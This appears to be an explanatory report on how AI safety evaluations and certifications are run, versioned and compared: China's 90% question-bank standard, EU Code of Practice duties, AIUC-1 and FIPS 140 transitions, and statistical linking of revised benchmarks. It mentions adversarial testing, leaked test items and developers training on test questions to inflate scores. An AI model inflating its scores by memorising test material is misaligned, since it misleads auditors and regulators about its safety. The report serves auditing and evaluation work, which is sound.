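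In the test of answers, people check one sample and software checks another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must be acceptable. TC260 had required separate software checks with keywords and with classifiers. The 90% applies to the model's output before any further processing, so an auditor cannot present it as the share of answers seen by customers that are acceptable. AILuminate, by contrast, grades a system together with its filters.

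Both texts set stricter rules for the pass mark than for the question bank. TC260's version recommends a bank size and monthly updates, but missing them does not affect the overall verdict. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark in its main text but puts the rules on size, coverage, updates and sampling in an appendix "for reference". A company with a smaller or older bank could therefore claim to meet the standard, though a regulator might not accept the claim.

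### Who runs the test and what the company files

TC260 let the company run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. When the company files its service with the regulator, it submits a report that gives a result for every provision ("conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable") with supporting evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part must jointly sign the report. A self-assessment is not an attestation, because none of the signers is independent of the company.

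A company that fails a provision can show that another measure has the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply, and the report then concludes that the company partially meets the requirements. TC260 does not specify whether the report must include the test questions, and it leaves the format to the filing rules. The 2025 standard is also meant to support filing but has no rules on the report or its signatures. An auditor should therefore get the regulator's current filing instructions.

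### What a 90% pass rate means

Suppose two companies offer the same open-weight model. It gives acceptable answers to 99% of plain questions but only 80% of questions that disguise their purpose. If disguised questions make up 20% of the first company's question bank, the model scores 95.2% and passes. If they make up 60% of the second company's bank, it scores 87.6% and fails. Both banks can satisfy the rules on size and coverage, because neither text sets a level of difficulty. The company with the harder test gets the worse result, which gives companies a reason to write easy questions.

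A model can also reach the pass mark despite serious weaknesses. In a bank of 2,000 questions with only 20 on each of the 14 smaller risks, a model could fail every question on nine of those risks and still score 91%. Neither text sets a pass mark for individual risks, so an auditor should report the result for each risk.

Companies may also grade differently, because each writes its own procedure for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. The software check can use the company's own keyword list, which the company should update weekly, so the grader may change more often than the questions. The random draw of questions can also affect the result. A model that would pass 89% of a 2,000-question bank has about a 9% chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000. Since neither text limits the number of draws, an auditor should check that the company chose its sample before it saw any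 answers.

If one company scores 93% in March and 91% in April, the model, the questions, the grading or chance could explain the difference. The texts do not specify how many questions a monthly update must replace, so two successive question banks might share almost all their questions or none. If the company replaces 200 randomly chosen questions every month, about 565 of the original 2,000 will remain after a year. An auditor can compare results on those questions if the company has kept its old banks and answers.

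Even that comparison can mislead. The 2025 standard suggests, as one example of a safety measure, using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, but it does not require the company to keep these separate from the assessment questions. If a company trains its model on its own test questions, the model will do better on the ones the company keeps but may not do better on new ones.

The monthly updates to the question bank do not automatically lead to new assessments either. Both texts require regular monitoring, but they call for another in-house assessment only after an important update to the model. A company whose model has not changed could therefore rely on having passed a test drawn from a question bank that it has since replaced several times.

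### The EU's reference to the state of the art

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The article does not name a test suite, a version of one or a pass mark.

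The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists possible methods (question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people) but names no particular suites. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider can also show compliance with the Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

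The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best "at any given point in time". The state of the art goes beyond best practice, so a test that every developer reports may still not be good enough. A provider that relied on SWE-bench Verified in late 2026 would have trouble defending that choice, even though other developers kept reporting it after OpenAI's notice.

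Full evaluations under the Code must also be valid and reproducible. A provider can support a claim of validity by showing that it kept test data out of training, and a claim of reproducibility by having an outsider repeat the test successfully. Reproducibility can conflict with using state-of-the-art tests, which may be so new that no outsider has repeated them.

Providers must also define their own measurable levels of risk, based on what a model can do, and explain why a model at a given level is acceptable. If a level is defined as a score on a named suite and the suite changes, the provider will face the same problem as the developer with a three-hour limit on METR's scale.

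Under the Code, a change in tests can require a provider to update its Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office before release to explain why the risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reason to think that this explanation has been seriously weakened. The Code's examples include new evidence that an evaluation is a poor guide to behaviour outside the test, and major improvements in evaluation methods. A provider that had relied on SWE-bench Verified could have had to update its report after OpenAI's notice. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

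### When a new model counts as no riskier

Under the Code, certain requirements do not apply if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that the provider already considers safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not add to the risk. A lower score counts in the new model's favour because less capable models are usually less dangerous.

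If the reference model scored 60% on last year's release of a test and the new model scores 58% on a harder release, the new model may still be more capable. If both score 97% on a saturated test, the tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error, but an auditor should also ask the provider to run both models on the same release, one that neither has saturated.

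### Independent evaluators and the evidence they leave

If a model does not qualify as similarly safe or safer, both the provider's own staff and independent outside evaluators must evaluate it. The outside evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. If the provider cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, it can proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

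The European Commission considers 20 business days enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators get suitable access to the model, which can include a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not store or analyse the questions and answers from these evaluators' tests without permission, which helps keep hidden test items secret.

The evaluators' available reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. The Code asks them to evaluate the model but does not ask them for a signed conclusion that the provider has met all its obligations. An auditor can use their results as evidence for an attestation.

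The provider's Model Report must describe the tests and scoring and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider must keep detailed documentation of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If it relies on a claim that a method is state of the art, it must also record the reasons for that claim. Without that explanation, a later auditor would have to work out from memory or old publications which tests were available at the time.

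### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's obligations for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. Enforcement of the general-purpose model rules may still be slow; *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of its pace and resources.

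The AI Office's recent publications mostly concern the people who evaluate models or manage their risks. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports on a workshop about scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It gives the Office's current views, which may change. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published a week later, explains how providers should divide responsibility for risk among their staff. Neither document requires the use of a particular evaluation suite or release.

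### The case for each approach

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | A procedure and a 90% pass mark | A duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations |
| What can change | The questions, at least monthly | The whole method |
| Who chooses the test | The company writes the questions | The provider and its outside evaluators |
| Who sets the pass mark | The standard | The provider, which must justify it |
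| Main difficulty for an auditor | Two scores of 90% may not mean the same thing | Someone has to show that the test was good enough |

China's approach is easier to follow and check. A small company knows how many questions to write and what score it needs, and an inspector can count the questions and look at the date of the last update. Private questions that change every month are also harder to leak than a public suite. But meeting these numbers means little if the questions or the grading are poor, and the company controls both. Georgetown University's translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard also consider it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, because competition between Chinese AI companies is so intense.

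The EU's approach works better for dangerous capabilities that are developing quickly. A rule tied to version 1.1 of METR's suite, for example, would soon have become inadequate for the strongest models. Under the Code, a provider can switch to a better test without waiting for legislators. But two providers can reasonably choose different tests, and the AI Office may not disagree with either choice until the model is on sale. The proposed list of deprecated tests would at least show providers which ones to avoid.

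Chinese and EU regulators could make results more comparable without naming a permanent test suite. A Chinese regulator could add the same secret set of questions to every company's assessment. The EU's AI Office could ask a provider that changes tests to run at least one model on both the old and new tests.

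## How certificates are handled when the standard changes, in AIUC-1 and FIPS 140

A certificate usually lasts for a fixed period. If the organisation behind the standard revises the standard during that period, it has to decide what existing certificates can still be used for. The company behind AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, revises the standard every quarter but issues certificates that last a year. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. The government took more than seven years to replace one version with the next.

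### Who audits and who tests under AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements, which cover risks such as leaks of personal data, invented answers and unauthorised actions. An outside auditor assesses the developer's controls, AIUC tests the AI agent, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material, according to the company's *Response to Consultation*. AIUC submitted that document to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

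AIUC also decides who may audit. Schellman was the first firm it authorised, BSI also audits operational controls, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. (Fin is a customer-service agent from Intercom, one of the first certified companies.) Certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, so a company can start under one quarterly release of the standard and finish after AIUC publishes the next.

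The standard requires the quarterly tests but leaves their content open. For harmful outputs, it suggests "industry benchmarks like ToxiGen", a collection of hateful and harmless statements, and gives no version, number of questions or pass mark. An agent could therefore pass in April and again in July on different questions. For attacks on the agent, the standard suggests a 2023 classification from NIST, although the standard is revised four times a year and AIUC's reference list cites the 2025 edition.

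Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get one of these insurance policies, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

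AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. If another insurer paid most claims and AIUC earned a commission, AIUC would gain from each certificate and lose little when an agent failed. In its statement of interest to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance but does not mention insurance.

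The conflict of interest affects revisions too. A stricter requirement may reduce insurance losses, but it may also make paying customers fail at renewal.

### One revision and a company already certified

In its first update of 2026, AIUC retired requirement E007, on documenting approvals of system changes, and merged it into E004. E004 now requires developers to show which changes need approval, who is responsible for each, and that this person approved it.

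UiPath, which makes automation software, has been in the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) registry of AIUC-1 certifications since 26 February 2026. It needs approval records under either version of the standard. If its auditor used the old version, this year's report covers those records under E007 and next year's will cover them under E004. A buyer comparing the two reports might think AIUC had dropped the control rather than moved it.

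The registry lists the certification as "AIUC-1 v1.0", but AIUC identifies its releases by date or quarter, so the entry does not show which text applied. The entry was the same about six months later, after the July release.

AIUC merged another requirement, on sharing transparency reports, into E017, which is optional in the July release, so a company can get a certificate without meeting it. A buyer who wants to know whether sharing these reports used to be compulsory would have to look up the old text in AIUC's public change history.

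Changes that add controls are harder on buyers. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that a January 2026 revision introduced voice-specific controls. None of the 51 requirements specifies which release binds a company certified before a revision. Fin advises buyers to confirm which version an audit used, which suggests that the old release applies until the next annual audit. If so, a voice agent certified in December 2025 could keep its certificate until December 2026 without an audit of the new controls.

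The quarterly tests might cover voice sooner if AIUC updates them with each release. A buyer should ask AIUC to confirm both points in writing. The buyer should also ask for the latest retest results because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Seven years to replace FIPS 140-2

NIST published its plan for old FIPS 140 certificates years in advance. Vendors send their modules to accredited laboratories for testing, and a NIST programme reviews the results and lists the validated modules for the US and Canadian governments. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives most of the dates below.

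| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2019 | The US Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2020 | NIST begins accepting modules for validation under 140-3 |
| 22 September 2021 | NIST stops accepting new modules under 140-2, except from vendors with an approved extension |
| 1 April 2022 | The exception ends |
| 21 September 2026 | The remaining 140-2 certificates move to the historical list |

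NIST's page gives both 21 and 22 September for the last step, probably because the 21st was the last day the certificates counted as active. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* reports that they moved on the 21st.

FIPS 140-2 and 140-3 overlapped for six years, counting from the first 140-3 submissions. NIST needed much of that time because it was short of reviewers. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) reported a significant backlog, and NIST later warned that buyers might find few 140-3 modules for several years. A short overlap would have left government agencies with very few modules to choose from.

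The fixed end date also shortened the life of some certificates. A validation normally stays active for five years, but a module that NIST validated under 140-2 in September 2023 had only three. Vendors could still submit certain updates to modules with 140-2 certificates, as long as the updates did not extend the certificates' life.

NIST lets agencies keep using a module on the historical list, but only in existing systems. Every remaining 140-2 certificate moved to the list on the same day, so historical status isn't evidence that a module failed a test or has a known flaw. An auditor can still attest that the module met 140-2 when NIST validated it, though this doesn't show that it would pass under 140-3. MLCommons is stricter about deprecated AILuminate releases and requires publishers to label results from them "obsolete" and unfit for safety decisions.

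UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, instead withdraws a product's certification on the date the revised standard takes effect, unless the manufacturer has submitted a redesign that meets it. This keeps outdated designs from carrying the UL mark, but manufacturers have to finish the redesign by a deadline they did not choose.

A long overlap works for cryptographic modules because neither the modules nor the tests change much. An unmodified module performs the same operations in 2026 as it did in 2022, and NIST made few major technical changes to the requirements in 140-3. Publishing the tests also does little harm, because they still serve their purpose if a vendor studies them and then implements the encryption correctly.

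An AI agent can behave differently after a change to its model or instructions, developers can train on published test questions, and attackers keep finding new tricks. ChatGPT did not exist six years before the FIPS certificates moved. If the old and new versions of a standard for AI agents overlapped for that long, agents would still be certified on tests written before most of today's attacks.

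### What one model's score reveals about the next

Companies often keep quoting a score after replacing the model that was tested. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores still hold for the newer models. They took three successive generations of four families of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), 12 models in all. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, bias and safety, including one based on ToxiGen. The researchers asked every question in three prompt formats and averaged the results.

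This gave 40 changes in score from one generation to the next (four families, five tests and two steps). The average change, up or down, was 8.00 percentage points. To see how much of this could be chance, Fan and colleagues simulated models whose accuracy stayed the same across generations. The simulated scores changed by 2.22 points on average, so the real changes were 3.6 times as large. They treat this ratio as a description, not a significance test, because the simulation ignores that all the models answered the same questions.

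The families differed a great deal. The last three columns below are calculated from the scores that Fan and colleagues published.

| Family | Months from first to third generation | Average change (points) | Scores that fell | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 6 | 8.6 | 3 of 10 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | 7 | 11.3 | 7 of 10 | 26.6 |
| Mistral | 8 | 3.7 | 4 of 10 | 5.2 |
| Gemma | 13 | 8.3 | 5 of 10 | 9.6 |

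Newer models scored lower than their predecessors in 19 of the 40 cases. Qwen's largest fall was on a test of common misconceptions, from 51.3% to 24.7%, between two models of about the same size released about three months apart. A margin above the pass mark would have helped only partly. If every model had passed each test by exactly five points, its successor would still have failed in seven of the 40 cases.

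These figures can't be applied directly to an AIUC-1 certificate. Fan and colleagues tested small, compressed models with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the originals. The harness may also have caused some of the drift. It cut answers off after 64 tokens, and for one prompt format, which had the model reason first, it took the last answer letter in the output. A newer, wordier model could have reached that limit before giving its answer. AIUC-1 also covers whole agents, whose filters and tools may hide or amplify a change in the model.

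Even so, the study is good evidence against assuming that a score carries over within a model family. Fan and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer changes the weights, the size, the training recipe or the way the model reads its prompts. They do not recommend a fixed interval, because the gaps between generations were uneven. In three of the four families, all three generations came out within a year, so a 12-month certificate that carried over automatically would have covered two replacements of the model.

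Under AIUC-1, a developer must test a change internally before release if its own policy lists that kind of change as needing approval. The next outside test may be up to three months away, and customers could be using the new model until then. AIUC has suggested a stricter approach to the Financial Stability Board, in which banks would reassess an AI system after any material change, such as a new model, prompt, tool or permission. This is advice to banks and is not one of AIUC-1's 51 requirements.

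### What each instrument protects and costs

AIUC-1 and FIPS 140 use five instruments between them.

| Instrument | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Version named on the certificate | Buyers can look up the requirements that applied | Buyers have to compare releases themselves, and a label such as "v1.0" may not identify one |
| Expiry date | Nobody can rely on an old audit indefinitely | Companies pay for a new audit even if nothing has changed |
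| Overlap period | Vendors and auditors have time to switch, and buyers have enough products to choose from | Products can keep entering the market under the weaker version |
| Interim retest | A harmful change may come to light within months | Each test costs money and gives the developer another look at any hidden questions |
| Historical list | Existing systems can keep running, and the record of the old validation survives | Some readers will take "historical" to mean unsafe, and others will keep relying on the product for years |

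None of them deals with a system that changes the day after the audit. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which comes from AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, would cover this case by making findings lapse when a key assumption fails. For a certified refund agent, the assumptions might be that the developer still uses the same model and that the agent cannot refund more than $100 without human approval. If the developer raised the limit to $1,000, the finding about refunds would lapse that day, even if the certificate had eight months left.

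Someone has to monitor those assumptions. The developer is best placed to do so, but loses the attestation by reporting a change. A company that updates its agent every week might also rarely have a valid attestation. In its advice to banks, AIUC prefers to reassess only the controls that a change affects, which would reduce this burden. After a change to the refund limit, an auditor could test refunds and skip the questions about hate speech. This is much harder to justify when the model changes, since Fan and colleagues found large changes in results on tests of truthfulness, bias and safety.

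A sensible certificate for an agent would therefore name a dated release of the standard, expire within a year and lapse when the developer replaces the model, unless an outsider has already tested the new one. The overlap between releases should probably last months, because a company that has just finished a ten-week audit needs some protection from the next quarterly revision. But certifiers should stop issuing new certificates under the old release soon after that revision.

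The stated assumptions should also cover the tests, for example that the maintainer has not deprecated them and that their questions have not leaked. Interim retests need particular care, because an agent that breaks its rules more often in July than in April may just have been given harder prompts in July.

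## How scores from two versions of a test can be linked

Suppose last year's version of a chatbot broke the safety rules in 2.0% of its responses on the old release of a test, and this year's version breaks them in 3.0% on the new release. The chatbot may have become less safe, the prompts may have become harder, or both. Linking can separate these explanations by placing the two scores on one scale. It needs an anchor, either a system tested on both releases or an item included in both.

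### Running the old system on the new test

If the developer has kept last year's chatbot, the auditor can run it on the new version of the test. Suppose it breaks the rules in 3.6% of its responses on that version.

| Violation rate | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's chatbot | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| This year's chatbot | Not yet tested | 3.0% |

The chatbot improved by 0.6 percentage points on the new release, but changing the test raised the old chatbot's rate by 1.6 points. The headline rate therefore rose by 1.0 point (1.6 minus 0.6), which made the chatbot look worse even though it had improved.

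In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter in a reference work on educational testing, Moses (2025) calls this a single-group design because the same test takers sit both tests. The first test can tire people or give them practice for the second, so testing companies may have half the group take the tests in reverse order. A model with fixed weights and no memory between runs doesn't have this problem. Before relying on the 3.6%, though, the auditor should rerun the old chatbot on the old release. If it no longer scores about 2.0%, the harness, the evaluator model or the hosted chatbot has changed.

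The split into 0.6 and 1.6 points applies to both chatbots only if the new release is harder for each of them by the same amount. A fourth run, of this year's chatbot on the old release, checks this. MLPerf does something similar when a company reruns a retired benchmark to prove an old claim. There are three results worth telling apart:

- At 1.4%, the chatbot has improved by 0.6 points on both releases, and the change of test adds 1.6 points to both chatbots.
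- At about 1.7%, the chatbot's violation rate has fallen by a sixth on both releases. The two effects are still separable, but as proportions rather than points.
- At 2.9%, the chatbot has become safer on the new prompts and less safe on the old ones, perhaps because its developer trained it against the newer attacks. Whether it improved depends on the prompts, and the auditor should report both results.

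Sampling error limits what the auditor can conclude from the two runs. On 5,000 prompts, the old chatbot had 180 violations (3.6%) and the new one had 150 (3.0%). If the auditor treats the runs as independent, the 0.6-point improvement has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points and could be chance. Because both chatbots answered the same prompts, the auditor can also compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose both failed on 110 prompts, only the old one failed on 70, and only the new one failed on 40. The margin of error is then about 0.4 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor therefore needs the result for every prompt as well as the totals.

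The fourth run is harder to interpret because the check combines the errors of all four runs. Without prompt-by-prompt comparison, the check's margin of error is about 0.9 points. That is small enough to detect the reversal at 2.9%, but not to distinguish 1.4% from 1.7%.

### Linking through shared items

Often nobody can run the old AI system any more, as happened to METR with some older models. The auditor then has to link the scores using items that appear in both versions of the test.

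The simplest method is to compare the two systems on the shared items alone, which wastes everything the other items could add. Item response theory uses all of them. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the chance that a system answers an item correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, an estimate of whatever the items have in common, and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% for a system one unit above the item's difficulty and 88% for a system two units above it. On a safety test, a correct answer is one that follows the rules.

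Software calibrates a release by finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed answers. The prediction depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would fit the answers equally well. Someone therefore has to choose the zero point, and two releases calibrated separately will usually have different zero points.

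Suppose the maintainer sets zero at the average difficulty of the items in each release. The anchor items average 0.0 in the old calibration and 0.4 in the new one. The anchors have not changed, so the other items in the new release must be easier than those in the old one. Subtracting 0.4 from every value in the new calibration puts it on the old scale. A system with an ability of 1.2 in the new calibration then has an ability of 0.8. If last year's system had an ability of 0.9 on the old scale, the new system is slightly worse, even though its unlinked value was higher.

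The adjustment has its own error. If 20 anchors have shifts that average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin on the average shift is about 0.2. Adding new items does not reduce this error, because it comes from the anchors. The error moves every system's score on the new release in the same direction.

More elaborate models add a parameter for how sharply an item separates strong systems from weak ones, and another for guessing. Moses notes that these models usually fit the data better but are harder to explain. The one-parameter model gives the same ability estimate to any two systems that answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test, while estimates from the other models can also depend on which questions each system got right. An auditor whose readers have to understand the criteria has some reason to prefer the simpler model, provided it fits.

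### Leaked and drifting anchors

Suppose that five of the 20 anchors have leaked, and that systems tested on the new release have memorised the answers. The new calibration makes each of those five look 2.0 units too easy, so the anchor average falls from 0.4 to −0.1. The maintainer now adds 0.1 to the new system's ability estimate instead of subtracting 0.4. If that estimate is still 1.2 in the new calibration, the linked value is 1.3 instead of 0.8. Linked values are 0.5 too high for every system tested on the new release, including any that never saw the leaked items.

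The maintainer can find such items by comparing each anchor's difficulty in the two calibrations. In this example, 15 anchors shifted by 0.4 and five by −1.6. The median shift is still 0.4, and the five leaked items differ from it by 2.0 units. The leaked items pull the average shift down to −0.1, and relative to that average all 20 anchors would seem to have moved, the sound ones by 0.5 and the leaked ones by 1.5. The maintainer can drop the five and recalculate the link.

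*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a more formal version to compare English benchmarks with translations. For each language, the researchers chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They used the anchors to align the two difficulty scales, then tested whether each remaining item had shifted by more than its standard error could explain. Because checking hundreds of items will flag some by chance, they also controlled the expected share of false alarms at 5%. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when an item still behaves differently for two groups of test takers after this adjustment. The same procedure could compare older and newer AI models on a revised safety test.

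This kind of check finds items whose difficulty changed differently from the rest, so it would miss a leak that made all the anchors easier by a similar amount. One safeguard is to run the new items on several older models whose weights were fixed before the anchors became public. Their answers can place the new items on the old scale without relying on systems that may have memorised the anchors.

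Statistics can be used to find which items have changed in difficulty, but not why they changed. If newer chatbots have learned not to fall for role-playing tricks, prompts that use those tricks will become easier even if none of them has leaked. Dropping those prompts would remove a real improvement from the comparison. The maintainer has to look at the prompts and the answers, and should publish the result with and without the doubtful anchors.

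### When two scores are interchangeable

Educational testers call a link between two forms of a test "equating" when scores from either form can stand in for the other. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) sets out five requirements for equating. The examples on the right apply them to AI tests.

| Requirement | Meaning | How a revised AI test can fail it |
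|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both forms measure the same thing | The new release adds long conversations to a test of single messages |
| Equal reliability | Both forms measure it equally precisely | The maintainer cuts 2,000 items to 200 |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score | The maintainer uses an ordinary regression that predicts new scores from old ones |
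| Equity | Test takers have no reason to prefer one form | A weak system has a better chance of passing by luck on the shorter release |
| Population invariance | The same conversion works for every group of test takers | One developer's models saw the old questions in training and another's did not |

According to a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025), no equating procedure works adequately when tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. The module criticises the common belief that item response theory can get around such requirements.

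Revisions of AI tests often differ in these ways, because maintainers make saturated tests harder and may also add new kinds of task. Scores from most releases therefore won't be interchangeable, and a pass on one release does not automatically count as a pass on another. A weaker link can still show whether a system improved, if the improvement is much larger than the error in the link.

### Epoch AI's combined scale

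AI researchers sometimes have an advantage over educational testers because they can give every model every question. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used this to calibrate a large benchmark in pieces. The same models had answered all the questions, so it used them as anchors, adjusting the scale of each piece until the models' performance matched across pieces. Linking releases from different years is harder because fewer models have taken both.

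Epoch AI, a research organisation, has linked whole benchmarks with much sparser data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the authors work there. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Their formula resembles the Rasch model but treats an entire benchmark as if it were one item:

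score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose questions are similarly hard has a steep slope.

The scale fits existing results fairly well. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. But the mean squared error in Ho and colleagues' comparison of models was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points. This is accurate enough to study trends over several years, but not to infer that a system with a predicted score of 82% would meet an 80% pass mark on a test it hasn't taken.

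Ho and colleagues also checked how much their choices mattered. Fixing the scale's zero and unit with a different benchmark barely changed the results. Lowering the minimum number of benchmarks per model produced more outliers. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data did not determine the shape of the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that distances on Epoch AI's scale therefore depend on modelling assumptions.

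The current index has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet now sits at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, so these two models have no margin of error. Every other model has a 90% interval that describes its position relative to them. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty show why a link between tests is rarely a fixed number of points:

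| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An auditor should be careful about using the index to assess a particular product. Epoch AI combines results from different settings and takes each model's best score on each benchmark, so an index value may not describe any single system under test. The index's 59 benchmarks also still include SWE-bench Verified, despite its faulty tasks and leaked answers.

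### Bridging a revised benchmark

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after an audit found errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Model rankings stayed similar, but scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

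The combined index treats the two versions as separate benchmarks. About 43% of the problems in the main part of version 1 had errors, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the highest possible score and rescales version 1 results to match, which turns a score of 40% into about 70%. This assumes that no model could get credit on a faulty problem. If a model has taken both versions, only its version 2 score enters the index.

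Leaving out the older score prevents FrontierMath from counting twice in the index. Ho and colleagues had warned that splitting one benchmark into two doubles its influence in their method. But the omission also means that the index links the two versions only indirectly, through other benchmarks. An auditor who needs a direct link should compare the scores of models tested on both versions. The 203 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged could also serve as anchors.

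Smaller corrections need less work. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of version 1, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the repairs. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers. The other was in the problem itself, so it reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10%. When it raised the limit on how much text a model could use tenfold in November 2025, however, it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Older models that were not rerun might also have done better with the higher limit, so their scores are harder to compare with those of the rerun models.

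Zhu and colleagues describe a general procedure for such revisions in a proposal first posted in February 2026. The maintainer runs the same anchor systems under the old and new versions, on matching tasks where possible. It then reports how far each system's score shifted, how closely the two rankings agree, which systems changed rank and whether the revision affected some systems more than others. If the shifts are about equal and the rankings are stable, the maintainer can present the releases as a linked series, still labelled by version. Otherwise, it should treat them as separate.

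Several anchor systems are better than one because they show whether scores change consistently between releases. Suppose three systems' violation rates rise by 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 points under the new release. A fourth system, tested only on the old release, would probably also have risen by about 1.6 points. If the increases were instead 0.2, 1.6 and 3.9 points, the average would be similar but would poorly predict the fourth system's increase. An auditor who had run only the middle system would have seen a 1.6-point rise in both cases.

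Zhu and colleagues don't say how similar the shifts have to be. A maintainer should set a limit on how much they can vary before seeing the results, and an auditor should set one that suits the decision. Shifts that vary by half a point are harmless when a system is five points from the pass mark, but not when it is a quarter of a point away. The anchors also have to be the same kind of system as the one being tested. Bare models, for example, can't be used to link scores for complete agents, which have their own tools and instructions.

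### Three assumptions behind the link

Both the Rasch model and Epoch AI's scale assume that one number can describe a system's ability, but recent results show that a model's relative ability can depend on the subject. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. If a maintainer replaced half the mathematics questions in a mixed test with programming questions, Fable 5.1 would probably gain on Astra even though neither model had changed. No single adjustment for difficulty could correct both scores.

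A good overall fit doesn't rule out that the items measure several distinct abilities. *Validity* explains that scores on several tests can rise and fall together either because one general ability affects them all or because distinct abilities tend to go together, and both can produce exactly the same correlations. The practical check is to link each kind of item separately and see whether the results agree.

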